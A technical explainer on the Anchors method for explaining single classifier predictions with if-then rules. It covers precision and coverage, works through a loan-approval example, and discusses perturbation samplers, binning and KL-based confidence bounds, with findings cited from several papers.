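# How the Anchors method finds high-precision rules: precision, coverage and bandit-based search

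## What an anchor is, with a small worked example

Anchors explains single predictions of a machine-learning classifier, a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list. Each explanation is a short if-then rule. For a loan application, the rule might be that if the applicant has a high income and no past default, the classifier approves the loan, almost regardless of the rest of the form. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduced the method in this form, and it remains popular. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) mentions uses such as COVID-19 triage and vegetation maps, and names computing time as the method's major limitation.

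The method treats the classifier as a black box, so it requires only submitting inputs and reading the labels, without seeing the model's parameters or code. This matters because many accurate models, such as a neural network or an ensemble of 400 decision trees, are too complicated for anyone to understand as a whole. Local explanation methods instead explain one prediction at a time, in the hope that the model behaves simply near that input. Much of the demand for explanations comes from decisions about people. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) list loans, graduate admissions and job interviews as areas where automated systems now make decisions and where many have argued that the people affected have a right to an explanation.

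### What a linear explanation leaves open

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin developed Anchors because they were dissatisfied with LIME, their earlier method, which they presented in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for example by deleting words from a text, and queries the model on each copy. It then fits a linear model with a few terms to the outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. For a text, the user sees a few words, each with a positive or negative number. This is feature attribution, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines as a split of one prediction into contributions from each feature. An anchor has no such numbers, because it is a rule that either includes a feature or doesn't.

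A reader cannot tell which other inputs LIME's weights apply to. Suppose a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative labels the sentence "This movie is not bad." as positive, and LIME gives the word "not" a positive weight. That weight is accurate near this sentence, since "bad" without "not" is a complaint. But it would mislead a reader into expecting "not" to help in a sentence containing "not good" as well. The anchor for the first sentence is the rule that if "not" and "bad" are both present, the prediction is positive. The anchor for the second is the rule that if "not" and "good" are both present, the prediction is negative. A reader can tell whether either rule applies by checking that both of its words are present.

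A fidelity score would help a LIME user somewhat. In the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out that one can measure how well the linear fit matches the model on the altered copies and show the user the result. But such a score is an average over a region, and Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, found that the average can hide a much worse fit near the point being explained. Burger trained a small neural network on a synthetic two-dimensional problem, picked 50 points on its decision boundary and fitted a simple logistic model around each. The mean squared gap between the simple model's probabilities and the network's was 0.0536 over the full neighbourhoods and 0.1094, about twice as large, within a distance of 0.3 from the explained point. Points on the boundary are a hard case and the gap may well be smaller elsewhere, but borderline decisions are arguably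 the ones people most want explained.

*Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) also lists the complaint that repeated LIME runs on the same input can return different weights. Anchors relies on random samples too, so its results can also vary between runs.

### The definitions

Write f for the classifier and x for the instance, the input whose prediction needs explaining.

A **predicate** is a condition on one feature that x satisfies, such as "age between 28 and 37" or "the word bad is present". A **rule** A is a set of predicates joined by AND. A(z) = 1 means the input z satisfies every predicate in A. The empty rule has no predicates, so it applies to every input.

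The method varies the instance to find out which features matter. It draws the altered versions from the **perturbation distribution** D. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues randomly replaced words with similar words of the same part of speech; for tables, they took the values from other rows of a dataset. D(z|A) is D restricted to inputs that satisfy A. With A = {not, bad}, those two words stay in place while the rest of the sentence changes.

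The **precision** of a rule is the probability that the classifier gives such a restricted input the same label as x:

prec(A) = P( f(z) = f(x) ), for z from D(z|A)

Its **coverage** is the probability that an unrestricted altered input satisfies the rule at all:

cov(A) = P( A(z) = 1 ), for z from D

*A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) includes an example of a positive restaurant review whose anchor consists of the words "great", "not", "bad" and "fine", with precision 0.97 and coverage 0.12. The paper measures coverage over a collection of real reviews instead of altered copies of the one review, so 0.12 means that 12% of the reviews in the collection contain all four words. Interpreting a coverage figure requires knowing which distribution was used to calculate it.

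An **anchor** is a rule that x satisfies and whose precision is at least τ, the **precision threshold**, which is usually 0.95.

For an arbitrary black box nobody can compute the precision exactly. The method estimates it from samples, and samples can mislead, so the definition needs one more quantity. The **failure probability** δ is the allowed chance that a statement made from samples is wrong, 0.05 in the 2018 paper. The requirement on a rule becomes P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ. The precision of a given rule is a fixed number here, and the outer probability refers to the luck of the sampling. Many rules may meet the requirement, and among them the method prefers the one that applies to the most inputs:

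maximise cov(A) subject to P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

With d available predicates there are 2^d possible rules, which is over a billion for d = 30, so in all but small cases the method has to search for an approximate answer.

Without coverage in the objective, a rule that fixes every feature of x at its exact value would trivially solve the problem. D(z|A) would then produce only copies of x, which f labels the same as x, so the precision would be 1. The rule would be useless because it would be an anchor for any classifier, and we would learn nothing about this particular one from it.

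Real searches sometimes end close to it. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a man in a census dataset for whom the model predicted a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000. His anchor needs nine predicates, and the dataset has twelve features. A reader can learn little from it except that he is near the decision boundary.

Alibi, Seldon's open-source explanation library, sorts numeric features into ranges, so even a rule that mentions every feature admits inputs that differ slightly from x. According to the library's documentation, Seldon's *Anchors*, sometimes no rule then reaches the threshold, and the library returns the best rule it has, even though that rule is not an anchor. If the classifier gives nearly every input the same label, as it may on very imbalanced data, the empty rule reaches the threshold, with coverage 1.

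### The loan example

In this example, a bank's classifier uses four yes-or-no features: high income (I), no past default (N), a guarantor (G) and long employment (E). It approves an applicant if I and N both hold, or if G and E both hold, and otherwise rejects. The applicant here has a high income, no past default and long employment, but no guarantor. The classifier approves because I and N both hold. Long employment has no effect because it only counts with a guarantor.

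Let the features vary independently under D. I, N and E each hold with probability 0.5, and G with probability 0.6. The available predicates are I, N, E and "no guarantor", the four facts about this applicant. Since the label to preserve is "approve", the precision of a rule is the approval rate among inputs that satisfy it.

Under the empty rule, I and N hold together with probability 0.25, G and E with probability 0.30, and all four with probability 0.075. The precision is 0.25 + 0.30 − 0.075 = 0.475. Now fix I. Approval needs N, or else both G and E, which gives 0.5 + 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.65, and fixing N instead gives the same by symmetry. With E fixed, approval needs G, or else both I and N: 0.6 + 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.70. Fixing "no guarantor" closes one of the two routes and leaves only I and N, so 0.25. With E and I fixed, either N or G will do: 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.80. With I and N fixed the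 classifier always approves. All sixteen rules work out in this way:

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| empty rule | 0.475 | 1 |
| I (same for N) | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| E | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| no guarantor | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| E and I (same for E and N) | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| **I and N** | **1.00** | **0.25** |
| I and no guarantor (same for N) | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| E and no guarantor | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| E, I and N | 1.00 | 0.125 |
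| I, N and no guarantor | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| E, I and no guarantor (same with N for I) | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| all four | 1.00 | 0.05 |

At τ = 0.95 four rules qualify, and all of them contain both I and N. The best is "I and N" alone, which has the highest coverage at 0.25. Adding long employment halves the coverage to 0.125 with no benefit, and the full description of the applicant has the lowest coverage at 0.05.

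A longer rule never has higher coverage than the shorter rule it extends. Precision usually rises as a rule grows, the pattern Yu and colleagues describe, but adding "no guarantor" to the empty rule lowers it from 0.475 to 0.25. The predicate with the highest precision on its own, long employment, is not in the best anchor.

A linear explanation could fit approval (1 or 0) to the four features by least squares over the whole of D. With independent features, each weight equals the approval rate with the feature minus the rate without it. The weights are 0.45 for long employment, 0.375 for a guarantor and 0.35 each for I and N, so the largest weight is on a feature this applicant could lack and still be approved. LIME's proximity weights can shrink the region until only the applicant and the four one-feature changes count. The fitted weights then become 1 for I, 1 for N and 0 for the other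 two. Both fits are correct for their own region, but someone who sees only the weights cannot tell which region was used.

The anchor is also incomplete. It gives a sufficient condition for approval, but three quarters of the inputs under D fall outside it. Inputs that do not satisfy "I and N" account for 0.225 of the 0.475 overall approval rate, and the anchor does not show that a guarantor plus long employment also works.

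The precision of exactly 1 in this example also matters. An anchor with precision 0.95 allows exceptions, and you can't tell from the rule where they are. Günther and colleagues prove a theorem about this for decision trees, with precision measured over the data distribution. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of labels on a random sample of inputs that the single prediction had left possible. If the trees can be arbitrarily deep, an anchor with precision below 1 is never informative, because for any labels on the sample, some tree fits them and still gives the anchor its stated precision. Anchors with precision 1 are informative, and so are imperfect ones if the depth of the tree has a known limit. This is a worst-case result, and few real models have exceptions placed so unfavorably. Still, going from "95% of perturbed inputs" to "this next applicant" requires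 assuming that the model is reasonably simple.

### What readers make of rules and weights

In the 2018 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors and LIME on 26 students with some training in machine learning. The students predicted the model's label on new cases and could answer "I don't know". On the census income data, after one explanation, students with an anchor were right in 100% of the cases they answered, against 68.3% with LIME, but they answered only 43.1% of the cases, against 89.2%. On data about reoffending, the two groups were about equally accurate after one explanation (97.8% and 98.1%). After a second explanation, LIME users were slightly more accurate on income and anchor users were much more accurate on reoffending. Anchor users were faster throughout.

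Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, removed the option not to answer. They also balanced the cases so that guessing the true label did not help, and compared each person's accuracy before and after seeing explanations. On tabular data, LIME raised accuracy by 11.25 percentage points. Anchors raised it by 5.01 points, which was not statistically significant, and on text neither method made a clear difference. Requiring an answer puts narrow rules at a disadvantage, because people must also answer on inputs the rule does not cover. When answering is optional, they can skip those inputs. Anchors therefore seems strongest where a confident wrong answer is worse than no answer.

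### From aLIME to the present procedure

The idea first appeared in a short paper, *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), under the name aLIME, for "anchor LIME". *Nothing Else Matters* already contained the definition of precision and the warning about "perfectly precise (yet useless)" rules, but its objective was different. The goal was to find the shortest rule with precision at least 1 − ε, where ε was 0.05. Length was a proxy for the reader's effort, and longer rules also tend to cover less. The greedy algorithm added one predicate at a time, always the one that gave the highest precision. It used Hoeffding bounds to decide when one candidate had beaten the others. These are a standard way to limit how far an observed average is likely to be from the true one.

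The 2018 paper made coverage the objective and replaced the Hoeffding comparison with KL-LUCB, an algorithm that decides which candidate to sample next. Its search also keeps several rules at once, a technique called beam search. Lopardo and colleagues found in 2023 that the original authors' code for text by default still minimises rule length, the older objective, because coverage takes a lot of computation and a collection of documents is often unavailable.

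The notation also changed. ε previously set the precision threshold, but in the 2018 paper it is the tolerance, meaning how far the chosen candidate's precision may fall below the best candidate's. The paper writes the precision threshold as τ, whereas Alibi calls it "threshold" and uses "tau" for the tolerance.

The published 2018 procedure runs as follows, with B = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 as its authors' settings.

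1. Query the classifier on x to get the label, list the predicates that x satisfies, and fix D.
2. Start from the empty rule.
3. Extend each rule in hand by one further predicate, in every possible way. Drop any candidate whose coverage does not exceed that of the best anchor found so far.
4. Use KL-LUCB to pick the B candidates with the highest precision, up to the tolerance ε. Each sample is one perturbed input that satisfies the candidate rule, plus one query to the classifier.
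5. Compare each of these B rules with τ. If the lower confidence bound on its precision lies above τ, the rule is an anchor. If the bounds still straddle τ, draw more samples until they do not.
6. Keep the anchor with the highest coverage and return to step 3 with the B rules. When no candidates remain, output that anchor.

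## Choosing the predicates and the perturbation distribution

The precision of a rule depends on the perturbation distribution D as much as on the classifier. To see this in the loan example, keep the classifier and the applicant as they were and raise the probability of a guarantor under D from 0.6 to 0.95. With long employment fixed, approval needs a guarantor, or else both a high income and no past default. The precision of the rule "long employment" was 0.70 and is now

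0.95 + 0.25 − 0.95 × 0.25 = 0.9625

This exceeds τ = 0.95, so the rule is now an anchor. Its coverage is 0.5, twice that of "high income and no past default", so the method now selects it instead. The switch happens once the guarantor probability exceeds about 0.933.

This applicant has no guarantor, though, and the classifier approves only 25% of perturbed inputs with long employment and no guarantor. The exceptions to the new rule make up 3.75% of the inputs it covers, and all of them are in the small group without a guarantor. Someone who reads "long employment, so approved" would misunderstand why this person got the loan.

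The arithmetic is right, and a D in which 95% of samples have a guarantor would be reasonable for a bank whose customers nearly always bring one. The rule leaves the guarantor out because almost every sample from D has one. An anchor can omit any condition the classifier depends on if nearly all samples from D meet it.

Before the Anchors search starts, the user chooses which predicates a rule may contain and how to fill in the features that a rule leaves free. If the user doesn't choose, the software uses its defaults.

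### Tables: turning numbers into ranges

Yu and colleagues define a predicate as a test of whether one feature equals a particular value. A rule requiring an income of exactly 45,210 would apply to hardly anyone, so the tabular versions of Anchors sort numeric features into ranges, or bins.

The usual bins are quantiles. Quartiles cut the training values into four groups with equal numbers of rows, and deciles cut them into ten. In Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_tabular*, each cut yields one predicate, which states which side of the cut the instance's value lies on. Quartiles therefore give three predicates per numeric feature, and deciles give nine. A range with two ends, such as "age between 28 and 37", takes two predicates in Alibi.

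Quantiles are easy to compute, and every bin contains enough rows to sample from. But the cuts depend only on the data and may be far from where the classifier's output changes. Suppose "high income" in the loan classifier means more than 40,000, the applicant earns 45,000, and the applicant's bin runs from 30,000 to 50,000, with half of its rows above 40,000. A rule that fixes the income bin, no past default, long employment and no guarantor has a precision of only 0.5, because the classifier approves only when the income drawn from the bin exceeds 40,000. The highest precision that any rule can reach is 0.80, for "no past default and long employment", so the search cannot find a rule that reaches 0.95, however long it runs.

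One symptom of a badly placed cut is a rule that mentions nearly every feature and still has low precision. Alibi stores some perturbed inputs on which the rule holds but the label changes. If these all have incomes at the lower end of the bin, the cut is in the wrong place. A cut at 40,000 would bring the rule "income above 40,000 and no past default" back to a precision of 1. Finer bins are more likely to put a cut close to the classifier's own threshold, but they add candidates to the search. They also reduce coverage when a predicate names a single bin, since a decile contains 10% of the rows and a quartile 25%.

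Another option is to use the labels to place the cuts. Delaunay, Galárraga and Largouët (2020), in *Improving Anchor-Based Explanations*, replaced quantiles with a binning method based on the Minimum Description Length Principle. Lopardo and colleagues describe the method as learning the smallest number of intervals that separates inputs of different classes. Delaunay and colleagues found it gave the best balance of precision and coverage overall, with shorter rules, although quartiles did better on the census income data. The classifier must label every training row before the first explanation.

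Amoukou and Brunel (2021), in *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules*, don't bin features beforehand. Their method first looks for the smallest set of features that, when fixed at the instance's values, keeps the prediction the same with high probability. It then widens each value into an interval and keeps the largest box in which this still holds. The condition must hold at every point of the box, whereas an anchor only has to reach τ on average over its range. If 96% of the rows in an income bin are above 40,000, the bin combined with "no past default" would pass as an anchor, even though 4% of the bin's rows are on the wrong side of 40,000. Their condition would end the interval at 40,000.

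The probabilities come from a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each learn from a random part of the data. To leave a feature out, the method sends an input down both branches wherever a tree splits on that feature, then averages over the training rows in all the leaves the input reaches. This requires no queries on artificial inputs, but the quality of the estimate is limited by how many training rows resemble the instance, whereas Anchors can generate any number of inputs.

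### Tables: filling in the rest of the row

To draw a perturbed input, Ribeiro and colleagues fixed the features in the rule and sampled the rest of the row as a whole. Alibi's code does this by drawing a random training row and overwriting the features in the rule with values from another training row that satisfies the rule. Correlations among the fixed features and among the free features survive, because each group comes from a single row, but any correlation between the two groups is lost.

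Two obvious alternatives are to use only real rows that satisfy the rule and to draw every free feature separately. The difference matters when features are correlated. Suppose that only 30% of the bank's applicants with long employment have a guarantor, compared with 90% of the other applicants. The overall share is still 60%, and income and past defaults remain independent of all other features.

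| How the perturbed inputs arise | Precision of "long employment" | Precision of "high income" |
|---|---|---|
| Real rows that satisfy the rule | 0.475 | 0.575 |
| A whole random row, with the rule's features pasted in | 0.70 | 0.575 |
| Every free feature drawn separately | 0.70 | 0.65 |

For the rule "long employment", pasting gives too many guarantors because the rest of the row comes from the general population. The rule "high income" fixes neither employment nor guarantor, so taking a whole row preserves the link between them and gives the same answer as real rows. Drawing the features separately breaks that link and overstates how often the two occur together.

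Sampling real rows can produce an anchor on a feature that the classifier ignores. For example, a classifier might ignore postcodes in a town where nearly everyone in one district has a high income and no past default. Among real rows, "lives in that district" would have high precision and could become an anchor. Pasting avoids this because changing an ignored feature in a random row doesn't change the model's output, so the rule's precision stays at that of the empty rule. People who ask for an explanation usually want to know about the model, which is a good reason to use pasting, since it shows how fixing the feature affects the output rather than which label similar people tend to get.

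The drawback of pasting values into random rows is that some of the resulting rows describe no real person. The nine-predicate census anchor in the first section contained "husband", "married" and "male" as separate predicates. Pasting "husband" into random rows produces husbands who are female or have never married. The classifier's predictions can't be expected to be sensible on these rows, and the search may add "married" and "male" only to exclude them. A rule whose predicates mostly repeat each other is a sign that this has happened.

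Alibi may also need more inputs than there are training rows matching the rule. It then uses the matching rows it has, followed by rows that match part of the rule, and fills in the missing features one at a time. As a result, when the rule is long and the table is small, the inputs lose even the correlations among the rule's own features. If no training row has a value in the required numeric range, Alibi prints a warning and draws from the feature's entire range, so some of the resulting inputs don't satisfy the rule.

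*Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) tests Anchors on decision trees, using both the training data and uniformly sampled data. At the default threshold of 0.95, Anchors failed to give rules that were both precise and short under either distribution. The rules often included features that do not appear on the path the instance takes through the tree. These features can affect precision when the rule leaves some of the path's features free, because perturbed inputs can then take other paths. But fixing the path's features alone would give a precision of 1, so a precise rule does not need features from elsewhere in the tree. The paper also notes that the Anchors implementation can generate samples from outside the input distribution.

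### Text: three ways to replace a word

Rules for text refer only to words that are present, although Delaunay and colleagues proposed adding conditions on absent words. The method must change the words outside the rule, and Seldon's documentation describes three ways to do this.

The simplest option replaces a word with UNK, a placeholder for an unknown word. It is fast, needs no other model, and is the default in both Alibi and the original code. If the classifier only counts words from a fixed vocabulary, UNK is the same as deletion, so the sampler never adds a word that might count against the prediction. A rule consisting of the word "great" is never tested alongside "terrible" unless the review already contains "terrible". The precision of 0.97 in the restaurant example from the first section describes copies of one review with words removed, while the coverage of 0.12 comes from real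 reviews. Together they do not show that 97% of the reviews containing those four words are positive.

The second way, used in the 2018 paper, replaces words with similar ones, choosing closer words more often. The resulting texts stay grammatical and can introduce new evidence, since word vectors tend to place opposites such as "good" and "bad" near each other. But the texts can still be strange. Ribeiro and colleagues explained why a system that answers questions about a photograph gave the answer "dog" to "What animal is featured in this picture?". The perturbed questions included "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?", and the system answered "dog" to that as well. The anchor was the single word "What". The odd question was useful here because it showed that the model's answer hardly depended on the question.

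The settings of a similar-word sampler can cause a rule to omit words that the prediction depends on. Seldon's version by default changes only nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs, prepositions and determiners, and it never changes possessive pronouns or the word "be". It also leaves alone any word for which it finds no neighbour. All of these words stay in every perturbed text, as if the rule contained them. For example, some taggers class "not" as a particle, which the sampler does not change by default. The anchor for "This movie is not bad." could then shrink to "bad", even though "not" was present in every perturbed text. Reading twenty or so perturbed texts before trusting a rule can help show which words never change.

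The third way is to hide some words and let a language model fill the gaps. A model such as BERT has learned to guess hidden words from their context, so its replacements should fit better than words picked by similarity alone. How well they fit depends on the settings. In "parallel" filling, the model processes the text once and the sampler picks each word independently, so neighbouring words may not go together. In "autoregressive" filling, each new word takes account of the earlier ones, but the model has to run again for every gap. The defaults in Seldon's *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_text module* are parallel filling and a uniform choice among the 100 most likely words, so the hundredth word is picked as often as the first. To save time, 100 samples also share ten patterns of gaps. Users who choose this sampler for its realism should make it favour the more likely words, because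 a uniform choice loses much of that benefit.

Lopardo and colleagues tried BERT replacement on 50 restaurant reviews. It was ten times slower than UNK replacement and gave longer anchors. The anchors may be longer because BERT's replacements sometimes carry evidence for the opposite label, so the rule has to fix more words to keep the prediction the same.

### The default text sampler as coin flips

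Lopardo and colleagues based their analysis on the February 2023 version of the original authors' code, which lacks the similar-word sampler of the 2018 paper. To make n perturbed texts, the code starts with n copies of the document. For each word outside the rule, it draws a number B from a binomial distribution with n trials and probability 1/2, picks B of the copies at random, and replaces the word in those copies.

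A given copy is among the B chosen ones with probability B/n, and B is n/2 on average, so the word is replaced in that copy with probability 1/2. It is replaced in both of two given copies with probability B(B − 1)/(n(n − 1)), which averages 1/4, the same as for two independent coin flips. The sampler therefore amounts to replacing each free word in each copy independently with probability 1/2. Alibi's UNK sampler uses the same procedure, with the probability as a setting.

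The coin flips apply to each occurrence of a word separately. LIME, by contrast, removes all occurrences of a word together. If a word occurs m times and the rule does not fix it, all m copies vanish with probability 2^(−m), so at least one survives with probability

1 − 2^(−m)

For m = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 this is 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, 0.9375 and 0.969. Suppose a classifier labels a review positive exactly when it contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good!" the anchor is correctly {very, good}. But if "very" occurs five times and "good" once, the rule {good} has precision 0.969, above τ = 0.95. Because this rule is shorter than {very, good}, the explanation omits "very", although the classifier still needs it. With four occurrences, the precision of {good} is 0.9375, which is below τ, so the anchor must keep "very". In 100 runs of the default code, Lopardo and colleagues found that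 "very" disappeared from most anchors when its occurrences increased from four to five.

As in the guarantor problem, the sampler satisfies the condition so often that the rule can omit it. With several frequent words, the survival probabilities multiply. If "very" and "good" each occur five times, a rule that omits both has a precision of 0.938, which is below the threshold, so one of them remains in the rule. If each occurs six times, the precision is 0.969, and even a rule with no words reaches the threshold.

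A stricter threshold helps only a little, since at τ = 0.99 the word can still drop out once it occurs seven times. Raising the replacement probability to 0.9 helps more, because a word would then need 29 occurrences to drop out at τ = 0.95, but each perturbed text keeps only a tenth of the free words. How much this matters depends on the texts. The restaurant reviews that Lopardo and colleagues used averaged 11 words, and few words occurred more than three times. Their Yelp reviews averaged 133 words, and some words occurred more than ten times.

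### Which words the anchor picks

Lopardo and colleagues tested whether Anchors finds the right words when those words are already known. They simplified the search so that it examines every possible rule, keeps the shortest ones that reach the precision threshold, and selects the most precise of those. The resulting anchors largely matched those of the default code, with a Jaccard similarity between 0.87 and 1.00 for five kinds of classifier on restaurant reviews, and between 0.68 and 1.00 on the longer Yelp reviews. Jaccard similarity is the number of words two sets share divided by the number of distinct words in the two sets combined.

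Their classifiers represent a text by TF-IDF, which multiplies each word's count by a weight v that is larger for words few documents contain. A linear classifier multiplies each of these products by the word's coefficient λ, adds up the results and a constant, and predicts "positive" if the total is above zero. The coin-flip sampler makes the counts random, so the total is a sum of many independent terms and roughly follows a normal distribution. Fixing one occurrence of a word raises the mean of the total by λv/2 and removes that occurrence's randomness. Fixing the words with the largest λv therefore raises precision the most. Lopardo and colleagues proved that, under a mild condition on the constant, the exhaustive search with this normal approximation in place of the exact precision adds words in decreasing order of λv until the rule reaches the threshold, and never includes a word with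 a negative coefficient.

A neural network is roughly linear near a given input, so they conjectured that the same ranking would work with the network's partial derivatives in place of λ. For each anchor, they took as many top-ranked words as the anchor contained and measured the overlap. They ran the default code ten times on each review that the model labelled positive, and looked separately at low-confidence reviews.

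| Model and reviews | All positive reviews | Confidence below 0.85 | Confidence below 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, Restaurants | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Logistic, Yelp | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Logistic, IMDB | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| 3-layer network, Restaurants | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| 3-layer network, Yelp | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| 3-layer network, IMDB | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 10-layer network, Restaurants | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
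| 10-layer network, Yelp | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 10-layer network, IMDB | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| 20-layer network, Restaurants | 0.73 | – | – |
| 20-layer network, Yelp | 0.60 | 0.81 | – |
| 20-layer network, IMDB | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

The overlap is mostly good for uncertain predictions and much lower over all reviews, especially long ones. When a model is very confident, the sampler has to remove many words before the label changes. Many different short rules then reach the threshold, and the default code picks one more or less at random because it skips the final step of choosing the most precise. If "delicious" appears in the anchor for a glowing review, that doesn't mean it mattered more than "wonderful". Running the explainer several times shows whether the choice is arbitrary. Not every document shows this variation. For a 10-layer network on restaurant reviews, half of the documents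 had the same overlap in all ten runs.

With BERT replacement, the overlap for the 3-layer network was 0.83 on the 50 restaurant reviews, so the ranking does not seem to depend on UNK. But this was one small network on short texts, and the networks in the table all use word counts. Models that use word order could behave differently.

For a classifier that predicts "positive" if a text contains "good", or both "not" and "bad", the exhaustive version provably returns "good" alone when the text satisfies both conditions. As with the loan anchor, the rule doesn't show the other route to the prediction. The exhaustive version also never includes a word that the classifier ignores, since dropping the word would shorten the rule without changing its precision. This proof assumes exact precisions. The default code uses estimates and an approximate search, and it can include ignored words. Lopardo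 and colleagues gave the word "indie" a coefficient of zero in a logistic model and ran the default code 100 times, and "indie" still appeared in four of the anchors. They suspect that the search procedure is responsible. An unexpected word in the anchor from a single run is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it.

### Images: superpixels and fill

A single pixel means nothing to a reader, so Anchors first divides an image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar colour. A predicate holds when one patch appears as it did in the original image. Alibi offers three standard segmentation algorithms and accepts a custom function. The patches limit what a rule can express, as bins do for numbers. If one patch contains both a dog's ear and the sofa behind it, no rule can separate the two. Very small patches give the search many more candidates, and a single patch may have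 too little effect to detect.

By default, Alibi fills each patch outside the rule with its average colour, which takes little computation and requires no other images. But this preserves the colour. If a classifier recognises a football pitch by its green, it may still recognise one from flat green patches, and the anchor can then omit the grass. Flat patches with sharp edges are also unlike anything in a photograph.

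Ribeiro and colleagues placed parts of a different picture over the free patches. This removes the original colour and fills the patches with real textures. It may also introduce objects that push the model towards another label, so the precision depends on which pictures the user supplies. For a picture of a beagle, the anchor covered several parts of the dog. Some of the perturbed images showed these parts under water, in the sky or on a human body, and the network still gave "beagle" more than 90% probability, so the prediction did not require legs or a plausible setting. Ribeiro and colleagues called this distribution "quite unrealistic" and warned against using it to compare explanations across images.

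A sensible check is to run Anchors on the same image with both fills. If the anchor moves from the dog to the background, the fill is influencing the result more than the image is.

### Inputs the model has never seen

Pasted rows, UNK texts and patchwork images are out-of-distribution, meaning they are unlike anything in the classifier's training data. A common complaint is that one then cannot tell whether the label changed because information was missing or because the input was strange. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argued in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that there is no such ambiguity for a single trained model, because replacing the features changed the prediction.

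Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to show what the model learned from its data. On inputs far from that data, the model has learned nothing, and its output depends on factors such as the random starting weights and the designer's settings. They give the example of a BERT model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Hiding the word leaves only BERT's mask token, which never appeared in that training. Given a positive word, the coin-flip sampler replaces it with this token about half the time. If the model happens to classify the bare token as positive, the empty rule has precision 1 and the word seems irrelevant. If it happens to classify the token as negative, the empty rule has precision 0.5 and the word becomes the anchor. A different random seed could therefore reverse the explanation without changing what the model has learned about words.

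Hase and colleagues then measured how much different ways of replacing words reduce a model's accuracy. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, a similar language model, ten times each on two text tasks, and hid 20%, 50% or 80% of the words in five ways. Accuracy fell least when they used the mask token or switched off the model's attention to the hidden words. Setting a word's internal representation to zero reduced accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than using the mask token. Averaging predictions over replacement words from a language model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

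That last figure seems to count against language-model infilling, but I would read it differently for Anchors, where

 a replacement is supposed to be able to change the label. Accuracy is only a stand-in for how strange an input looks. A language model that fills the gap in "a ___ film" with "dull" produces a perfectly normal sentence with a different sentiment, and the lower accuracy may partly reflect that.

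Their remedy is to train the model on masked inputs too. For each text in a training batch, they add a copy with most of its words hidden. This lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets and raised accuracy on masked inputs by up to 22.9 points. Retraining also changed how well explanations scored. One of their measures is how much confidence the model loses when only the explanation's words remain. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the loss with Anchors was 11.9 points for ordinary models and 31.0 for retrained ones. On the four other datasets in the main comparison, the loss stayed about the same or fell after retraining, so the distortion varies a lot by task. Retraining also requires control of the model, which many users of a black-box method lack.

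Someone who can't retrain the model can still bring D closer to real data. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) does this by looking for a small set of features that keeps the prediction the same with high probability under the data distribution. Amoukou and Brunel note that the method first has to learn this distribution. On images of handwritten digits, the paper compared its explanations with those of Anchors by estimating how often the label stayed the same. The anchors fell far below their 0.95 target, probably because Anchors reached its threshold under its own way of filling in the free pixels, and the comparison filled them in differently.

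## Estimating precision and what the guarantee covers

Once D is fixed, every rule has a definite precision. The method estimates it from n perturbed inputs that satisfy the rule. The observed precision, p̂, is the share of these inputs that get the same label as the explained instance. In the loan example, "high income and long employment" has a precision of 0.80, so the model approves 16 of 20 such inputs on average, though 14 or 18 would not be surprising.

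If 96 of 100 inputs match, the true precision could easily be 0.94 or 0.98. The method therefore computes a range of plausible values around p̂ and compares its ends with τ.

### From a count to a range

The range comes from the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for yes-or-no outcomes is

KL(p̂, q) = p̂ ln(p̂/q) + (1 − p̂) ln((1 − p̂)/(1 − q))

It is zero when q equals p̂ and grows as q moves away. Its use here rests on the Chernoff bound, a standard inequality. If the true precision is q, the probability of seeing a share of matches as high as some p̂ above q is at most e^(−n·KL(p̂, q)). Once that probability falls below δ, the value q is too low to be believable. The values that remain satisfy

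n · KL(p̂, q) ≤ β, with β = ln(1/δ)

The smallest such q is the lower KL confidence bound and the largest is the upper one. With δ = 0.1, β is 2.303, and 96 matches out of 100 give a range from 0.903 to 0.989. Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan (2013) used such intervals to compare bandit arms in *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection*, and Anchors uses both the intervals and the KL-LUCB algorithm from their paper.

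When every input matches, the divergence term is KL(1, q) = ln(1/q), so the lower bound is the q for which qⁿ = δ. A rule with a precision of 0.95 produces 45 matches in a row with probability 0.95^45, or 9.9%. So 45 matches out of 45 are just enough to rule out a precision of 0.95 or less at δ = 0.1.

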